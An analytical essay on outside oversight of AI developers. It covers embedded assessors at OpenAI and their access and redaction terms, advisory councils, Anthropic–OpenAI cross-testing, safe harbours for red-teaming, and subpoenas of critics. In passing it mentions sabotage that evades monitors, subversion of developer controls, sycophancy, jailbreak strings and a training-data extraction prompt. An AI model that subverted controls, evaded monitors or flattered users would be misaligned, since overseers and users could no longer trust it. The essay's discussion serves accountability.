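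Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing costs, devices and workspace. METR can also afford to be independent, because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, according to its list of updates. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to outside review, because OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

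An assessor that refuses the companies' money can still have an incentive to be gentle. If its reputation depends on having seen inside the leading companies, it needs them to invite it back.

### Scope

OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. These aims call for different contracts, because an assessor checking a claim needs the evidence for it, while one looking for blind spots must be able to investigate areas that nobody at the company thought to suggest.

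Most of the November agreements are better suited to checking claims. Apollo is to assess four of them:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' controls.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. The company may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create security risks or expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it was unfavourable.

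In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote publicly that OpenAI had taken the assessment's whole scope to be part of one model's training. Examining that training can't settle the third claim, which concerns what models did across the company after training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence decisions while talks were still open. Chen said that assessors had access to the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae notes that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes,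 2026) includes the same warning.

Chen may be right that the access will grow, since Apollo's assessment has two stages and the materials OpenAI listed in November were for the first. But the episode shows the value of Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo insisted on this right, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Without it, outsiders might have learned about the problem only from the final report, or from noticing that the report didn't cover internal use.

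In July 2026 METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate an AI system's behaviour after an incident, covering the questions to answer, the access needed and how to share the findings. In October it proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour at a company, designed to find the worst plausible outcomes from the company's agents. Investigators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its November announcement that METR's assessment there would be "less expansive" than this. The assessment covers only one training run, but METR sets its own priorities and chooses its own searches and experiments within it, so it has more room to find a blind spot than if it were checking a list of claims.

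All four assessors study models or tests of models, and none has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor with that job could have looked into the warning about monitoring that two employees reportedly gave executives before the Hugging Face break-in.

### What staff may say to an assessor

Outside assessors hear staff dissent mostly through conversation. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots", and METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report included an open call for staff willing to talk. Apollo can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest candidates. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the team, Apollo has to bring the company in before continuing the conversation.

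The list of approved people matters even if OpenAI draws it up in good faith. Suppose 20 employees understand a model's monitoring well, five of them have serious doubts about it, and an assessor has time to interview four. If the assessor picks four of the 20 at random, there is a 72% chance of meeting at least one doubter. If the assessor has to pick from a list of 16 that includes only one of the five doubters, the chance falls to 25%. A manager who picked the people best able to explain the system would tend to choose those who believe in it, without meaning to exclude doubters.

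OpenAI says that assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the list. Being asked is less risky for an employee than approaching an assessor, because the employee didn't start the contact. But the assessor has to know whom to ask for. OpenAI had dismissed three researchers over their dealings with outsiders only weeks earlier, so a cautious employee would probably wait to be asked.

Under a second rule, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

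Suppose the engineer who doubts the monitors tells Apollo that they miss sabotage on very long tasks. If Apollo has transcripts of long tasks, it can look for sabotage the monitors missed and publish what it finds without mentioning the conversation. The warning is then useful without identifying the engineer. If Apollo doesn't have the transcripts, it must ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI then learns that somebody raised the point, and it may not be hard to guess who, since Apollo talks only to approved staff and records its formal conversations.

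If the engineer accepts all the test results but thinks the remaining risk is too high, Apollo can't prove or disprove that opinion from logs. To publish it, Apollo would need OpenAI to attest that one of its own engineers considered the release unsafe. So Apollo's reports may well contain facts that staff pointed out, but they will probably contain little of what staff thought of the release, which outsiders have no other way to learn.

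The rule has a reasonable purpose. Employees can be mistaken or pass on rumours, and a formal attestation puts the company on record, which an informal remark does not. A company that gave a false one would be taking a risk if a court or regulator later saw the evidence. But checking facts doesn't require a veto over opinions. An agreement could let an assessor publish an anonymous count, for example that four of the eleven researchers it interviewed thought the monitoring inadequate, and let the company add its reply.

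Slack messages would fill some of the gap, because they include disagreements that staff wrote down before any assessor arrived. But Slack also contains personal conversations, and staff who knew outsiders were reading would write more carefully or move to private apps. Letting assessors search only the channels where teams discuss safety tests and releases would avoid most of these problems.

### Publication and redaction

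Nearly every company that lets in an outside assessor keeps a *redaction right*, a contractual power to remove specified kinds of information from the report. This does less harm to dissent if the assessor can tell readers that something was removed.

The summer pilot at OpenAI had the weakest terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, so if OpenAI had removed the most serious finding, readers might not have been able to tell. METR and Redwood accepted this for a pilot but said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

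The November agreements are better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may describe how the removal affects its conclusions. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and can say publicly if restrictions meaningfully affected the report. It will also list what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. This is useful because any refusal becomes public, so OpenAI has to consider how refusing will look.

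METR went further in its report on the four companies, stating at the top that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. That statement is very useful to readers, and every assessor should ask for the right to make it. An assessor with that right could also warn readers, without revealing any secrets, by leaving the statement out.

Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the decision to use a model internally is often the first release decision. If Transluce had been studying GPT-6.1 Astra, it could not have published its findings while OpenAI held the model back. Letting the assessor publish its conclusions after a fixed period, without the technical detail, would protect commercial plans nearly as well.

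Transluce's agreement partly makes up for this by giving it a route to the board. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or go to the committee directly. An objection from Transluce therefore can't stop one level below the people with power to halt a release, as the Thiokol engineers' objection did in 1986. The public can't know whether the committee will act on the findings.

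OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish, one of its seven principles for outside assessors that Constantin (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Delay makes sense for a software flaw that attackers could use, but much less sense when an assessor concludes that the evidence doesn't support a release. There is nothing to patch in that case, and waiting only makes it more likely that the model will be on sale before anyone reads the objection. A contract could set separate periods for the two kinds of finding.

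### Time and renewal

The OpenAI pilots last from six weeks to four months, but the company sometimes releases a new model every few weeks, so an assessor may finish studying one model after OpenAI has released its successor. A permanent team could follow a model from training to release and return to check whether the company had fixed earlier problems, which nobody did after the summer pilot.

The company also decides whether to invite assessors back. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to hold a further assessment of about eight weeks in 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. A reviewer of those decisions would want that information, and Transluce will get it only if the talks succeed. A team that needed to soften two paragraphs to be confident of being invited back might sincerely believe that the access was worth more to the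 public than the paragraphs. George Ball presumably believed something similar when he stopped raising Vietnam with Kennedy. A contract for two or three years, which neither side could end early without publishing a reason, would weaken that temptation.

### Outside review of risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a rule that certain risk reports would need outside review by people who knew AI safety research, had an incentive to be candid and had no major conflicts of interest. These reviewers would see the report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. No model had yet triggered the requirement, so the first reviews were voluntary trials. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has since gained the power to ask for a review of any report. This is important because otherwise Anthropic alone would decide when its own argument is due for review.

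These reviews have produced the clearest published disagreement between an outside assessor and an AI company. In its review of the February report on automated research, METR found that Anthropic's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the survey's small sample and to its coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Most of these objections required knowing the details of the survey.

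The timing was less good. METR published that review on 8 May, more than two months after the report. Its conclusions covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so they did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, as METR noted in its updated version. METR reviewed two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November, again two or three months later. Since Anthropic issues a report every three to six months, each review arrives in time to improve the next report but too late to affect most of the decisions the last one covered. Anthropic could give METR a draft a month before publication and publish the review with the report. METR would be judging an unfinished argument, but the board would receive its objections while still considering the report.

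### The fear of leaks

Reuters reported in October that AI companies worry assessors will take their secrets to rivals. The worry is reasonable because the same few organisations work with several competing companies, and METR has recently hired people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Wider access to a model also gives a thief more chances to tamper with it or copy it. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

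Some precautions hinder dissent very little. Assessors can work in the company's offices, on its machines, and leave their own devices outside. They can declare conflicts of interest and wait some months before working for a competitor, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on both. The approved list of interviewees and the ban on mentioning redactions hinder dissent much more and do less for security. An assessor who wanted to steal a model's design would find it in the code, and could learn little about it from a conversation about whether the tests were good enough.

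Secrecy can protect the assessor too. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial in which the company could not see the evaluator's test questions. This stops a developer from preparing its model for a test, and it suggests that a contract should list what each side may hide from the other.

### Bank examiners

People often compare embedded assessors to bank examiners, who have much more power. American regulators keep permanent teams at the largest banks, which can't choose the examiners, limit them to a few topics or end their stay. The law entitles the examiners to see the bank's records, and regulators can order a bank to change what it does. An assessor at OpenAI has none of these powers. If OpenAI refuses to hand over a document, Apollo can complain, but California's attorney general, who sued the company the week it announced the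 pilots, can ask a court to order the document's release.

AI assessors have one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings are normally confidential. Apollo and Transluce will publish reports, and publicity is their main source of bargaining power.

Even with legal powers, bank examiners haven't always been willing to dissent. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the danger. His 2009 report found that staff deferred to the banks they supervised and were afraid to speak up inside the New York Fed. Three years later the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner at Goldman Sachs, after she refused to soften a finding that the firm had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed said it fired her for her performance, and a court dismissed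 her lawsuit. Segarra's case suggests that an assessor's own employer needs a way of hearing dissent too. If one of Apollo's six people thinks the final report is too kind to OpenAI, Apollo should publish that view alongside the report.

Examiners also have detailed rules to apply, such as how much capital a bank must hold. AI assessors have few, though some evaluators have begun to write them. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to document the terms it worked under. AVERI, an auditing organisation that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, has defined four levels of assurance, from an audit of a company's systems over a limited time to continuous checking that could withstand attempts at deception. The November pilots are probably at the bottom of that scale or below it. METR has said its own earlier practices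 would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

Outside review is currently voluntary, but an Illinois law, SB 315, will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from 1 January 2028 and to publish summaries. The public will rely on a reviewer the company hired, as shareholders do with a financial auditor. The audits will cover compliance, so an auditor will be able to report that a developer skipped a test it had promised. The contract will still determine whether the auditor can also say that the developer ran every test and made a bad decision anyway.

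## Advisory councils, rival companies and uninvited critics

Apollo and Transluce have contracts that set out what they may see and publish, but most outsiders who think an AI company is making a mistake do not. A company may invite some of them onto an advisory council, or let a competitor's researchers test its models, but it isn't obliged to answer any of them. The rest have to find their own evidence and their own way to reach the company's decision-makers.

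### Google's council of 2019

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council to consider hard questions about its AI work, such as the use of face recognition. Google chose all eight members, who included a philosopher, a behavioural economist and a former deputy secretary of state. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, promised four meetings that year and a published summary of the discussions. The council could report on whether a project broke Google's principles but could not veto the project, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019).

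The argument that followed was almost entirely about who was on the council. Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, had campaigned against LGBT rights. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and Google's staff had recently protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US Air Force. Within a week, one member had declined the invitation, according to Time, and a staff letter against James had about 2,500 signatures, according to Gizmodo. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

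AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who called membership an "unpaid, toothless position" and doubted that four meetings a year were enough to understand Google's work. Her criticism would have applied to any eight members. But Google had publicly settled very little besides the members' names, so people argued about those. A company could avoid some of this by letting universities or professional bodies nominate half the members, and by saying beforehand which decisions the council will see and who will reply to it.

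### OpenAI's council and the erotic chatbot

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The company had been consulting many of the members informally since earlier that year, and then sought others in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight members. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) listed six, without Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford. OpenAI does not appear to have explained the change.

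The council meets regularly and advises the teams that work on ChatGPT. OpenAI says that individual members helped it decide which parental controls to build first, and that their feedback shaped the tone of the messages it sends parents when a teenager seems to be in distress. The council has no formal power, and OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it "remains accountable for the choices we make". This division of labour is reasonable, but when OpenAI announced the council, it did not promise to answer the council's advice in writing or to let members publish it.

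On the day OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon allow erotic conversations for adults who had verified their age. The senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired early in 2026 had opposed this plan. *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, describes the council's part in the dispute. Members expressed strong reservations, and OpenAI then told them that it was going ahead. At a meeting in January 2026 they were unanimous and furious, and warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find a way in. One member, thinking of ChatGPT users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with it, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

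OpenAI's age-prediction system at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, and about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million minors would have had access to erotic chats. It isn't publicly known whether the council saw the error rate.

OpenAI postponed the launch in early March, saying other products had priority, and shelved it indefinitely later that month. The council got the result it wanted, but probably not mainly because of its advice. Engineers had found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a small gain, and this may have been the decisive objection. Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot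 plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* (2026) credits employees and investors and does not mention the advisers. The January meeting alone did not stop the plan, but newspapers reported the advisers' anger about ten days before OpenAI dropped it, and that publicity probably added to investors' concerns.

Some OpenAI staff had a serious argument for allowing erotica. They thought a ban rested on the same reasoning people once used to ban discussion of gay life, and that adults should decide for themselves. Psychologists know more than executives about emotional dependence, but they have no special authority on how much freedom adults should have. That is a good reason not to give such a council a veto, but a company that overrules its unanimous objection should still reply to its members in writing.

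Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has firmer rights. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts and has committed to answer its policy recommendations publicly within 60 days. These rights cover only the questions that reach the board. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, the board complained that the company had announced the change hastily and outside its usual procedure.

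A council that exists for show tends to advise on how to launch a product but never on whether to launch it. Its members learn of decisions when the public does, and the company mentions their job titles more often than their advice. The best test is how the company responds to a unanimous objection. If it takes the council seriously, it will either change the plan or explain in public why it didn't.

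### Testing a competitor's models

Competitors know how to find faults in a model and have a commercial reason to look for them. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on models the other was already selling. Both switched off some of the outer filters that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic's tests, described in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), used a version of Claude to play difficult users in long simulated conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The main comparison used about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Another copy of Claude scored them, usually without being told which model it was judging.

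GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely than the Claude models to help with dangerous requests, including planning attacks on sporting events and making improvised bombs. A simple direct request was usually enough. But o3, which reasons before it answers, did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most tests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them, and some models encouraged simulated users who seemed to be losing touch with reality.

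OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were as good as or better than its own at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. On questions designed to prompt made-up answers, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, so they made fewer false statements but were less useful.

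Anthropic and OpenAI each published results that flattered the other, which is some evidence of honesty. But they also had reasons to be polite, since each held unflattering findings about the other and they exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings. The exchange was fair, because Anthropic's test setup suited Claude and caused GPT-4o and o3 to make errors with software tools in about 6% of conversations. However, outsiders can't know whether either company softened anything in return.

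Commercial rivalry also makes it harder for companies to test each other's models. Around the same time, Anthropic restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, according to SQ Magazine. A company that lets a competitor probe its models may show it how to copy them, and one that publishes harsh results about a rival will look as if it is advertising.

The exercise's effect on decisions is hard to see. All the models were on sale before the tests began, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 three weeks before the results came out. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing research priorities. Anthropic found that its next model, Claude Opus 4.1, was significantly better on misuse, but did not credit OpenAI's tests for the improvement. iAfrica reported that Nicholas Carlini, one of Anthropic's researchers on the project, hoped it would become a "regular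 practice". Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of their testing because of the work involved, and thought publishing the tests would reach more developers.

In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported a more formal arrangement. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, the companies were negotiating a legally binding contract under which each would get access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data. Rai (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that nobody had presented the deal as complete, and neither company appears to have announced a signed deal since. A signed deal would cover only models already on sale. No company wants to hand an unreleased model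 to its main competitor, but a company could run its competitor's tests itself before release, with an outside assessor watching, and send back the scores.

Also in September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told a briefing that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. The 2025 exercise was more useful to the public than a statement like this because it named the models and described how they failed.

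### Researchers who test models without permission

A university researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent enters the same prompts as someone who wants to make one, and the companies' terms of service usually forbid both. A researcher who gets caught may lose the account and be unable to repeat the experiment or check whether the company has fixed the problem. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce frames from well-known films almost exactly. Midjourney banned him, and banned him again when he opened new accounts to continue.

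Lawsuits are rarer but more frightening. American law on computer misuse is vague about whether breaking a website's terms can count as unauthorised access. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. In a February 2024 court filing, OpenAI accused the New York Times of paying someone to "hack" ChatGPT, because the newspaper had used unusual prompts to make it repeat articles. The Times was not a neutral researcher, since it was gathering evidence for a lawsuit, but a graduate student who read the filing could reasonably have worried.

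In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 colleagues asked AI companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who research safety in good faith and follow its rules for reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for the research, or would at least give reasons and hear an appeal. Companies might favour friendly researchers if they chose whom to protect, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies vouch for researchers instead. More than 350 researchers, journalists and lawyers signed an open letter in support.

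Attackers will also claim to be researchers. The legal promise still works fairly well, because it protects only people who kept to the rules, and a company can still sue anyone who sold stolen data or published a working recipe. Wrongful account suspensions are harder to prevent, since automated systems have to act within minutes on very little information. A quick appeal to a person would help, though researchers would still lose time.

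In 2025 Longpre and a larger group took the idea further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard form for reporting a flaw in an AI model, including how to reproduce it. Companies would accept reports about any kind of harm and give legal protection to the people who send them. A shared centre would pass each report to every developer it might affect, because different companies' models often have the same flaws. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and two other institutions found strings of nonsense characters that broke the safeguards of freely available models, and many of these strings also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude.

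In the summer of 2023, a team that included Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, found that ChatGPT would eventually start reciting its training data, including people's contact details, if told to repeat one word forever. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the 90 days that security researchers customarily allow. The report was easy to act on because OpenAI could reproduce the fault in a minute and knew exactly when everyone else would be able to. Most safety dissent comes without a quick test or a deadline.

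Companies have adopted the legal half of the safe-harbour proposal more readily than the technical half. After seeing a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its promise not to sue to cover research on "model vulnerability" and academic work on model safety. Anthropic, Google and Meta have made promises to people who report security holes, but these promises are better suited to website flaws than to findings about what a model will say. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for many companies, published standard wording that any of its customers can adopt to protect good-faith AI research. None of the largest developers seems to guarantee that researchers won't lose their accounts for doing honest safety research.

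A reporting programme is mostly for show if it excludes the harms people worry about most, or pays for reports on condition that nobody ever publishes them. It is also a bad sign if the company closes reports without saying whether it fixed anything.

### The subpoenas

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home. Calvin was the general counsel of Encode, a small non-profit campaigning for California's SB 53. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with state legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. NBC News found that the company had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a tiny watchdog group in Oklahoma.

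OpenAI's reason for the subpoenas was its legal fight with Elon Musk, who was suing to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional business. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that several groups had taken up the same cause soon after Musk sued, which raised the question of who was funding them, and that subpoenas were a normal way to find out. OpenAI had some reason to ask, since Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015 and was still one of its advisers.

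Calvin called the lawsuit a pretext for intimidating critics. Encode and the Midas Project both said Musk did not fund them. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said he would readily have answered a question about Musk, but OpenAI had asked about everyone his group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. He also said an insurer had refused to cover the group because of the subpoena.

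The breadth of the requests counts against OpenAI. The brief gave OpenAI a reason to ask Encode about Musk, but not to ask for its communications about SB 53. Calvin says that Encode sent written objections and OpenAI never followed up, which is odd if the documents mattered to its defence. Large companies' lawyers routinely ask for too much, so the requests may reflect habit more than a plan to frighten people, but the effect on a group with a handful of staff is much the same. The requests may also have deterred former OpenAI employees from talking to such groups, since their messages could end up with the company's lawyers.

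At least one person at OpenAI objected. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He stayed at the company, and became its chief futurist when it disbanded his team a few months later.

Campaigners have had the most influence on OpenAI when someone with legal power was listening. In May 2025 the company dropped a plan to end its non-profit's control of the business, saying it had done so after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have blocked the change. Many of the groups OpenAI later subpoenaed had been lobbying those officials. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed with Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, to merge their competing proposals for a California ballot measure on children's use of AI. A company has to negotiate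 with a group that can put a law in front of voters, whatever it thinks of the group's arguments. Where campaigners have no such route, a company can hold a round table after it has made its decision and publish a list of the participants.

### Critics who lack the facts

Companies have a point when they say that outside critics lack the facts. Anthropic's researchers were experts with special access, yet their setup made OpenAI's models look less competent than they were, and an amateur would have made worse mistakes.

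But once a product is on sale, outsiders can get many of the facts themselves. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, child-safety experts welcomed some of its features but said the company had to prove it could be trusted (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*). They had no test results at that point. By 8 October, Common Sense Media had tested the product extensively, found failures in five areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI can dispute the group's methods, but it can't deny that the group tested the product.

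Critics sometimes lack facts only because the company has withheld them. 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения* reports experts' complaint that OpenAI has published no error rates for its age prediction, which decides who gets the teenage version. The 12% figure from early 2026 is public only because of a leak. Publishing the rate would tell rivals almost nothing and would not help teenagers fool the system, so secrecy is hard to justify, and a company that withholds such a number can't fairly complain that its critics are guessing.

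Criticism can be worth reading even when most of it is mistaken. Suppose outsiders send a company 200 reports in a year, each takes half a day to check, and 180 turn out to be wrong or describe something the company already knew. The company spends 100 working days and learns of 20 flaws it had missed. That is about a week of one person's time per flaw, even though a manager could truthfully say that 90% of the critics didn't have the facts.
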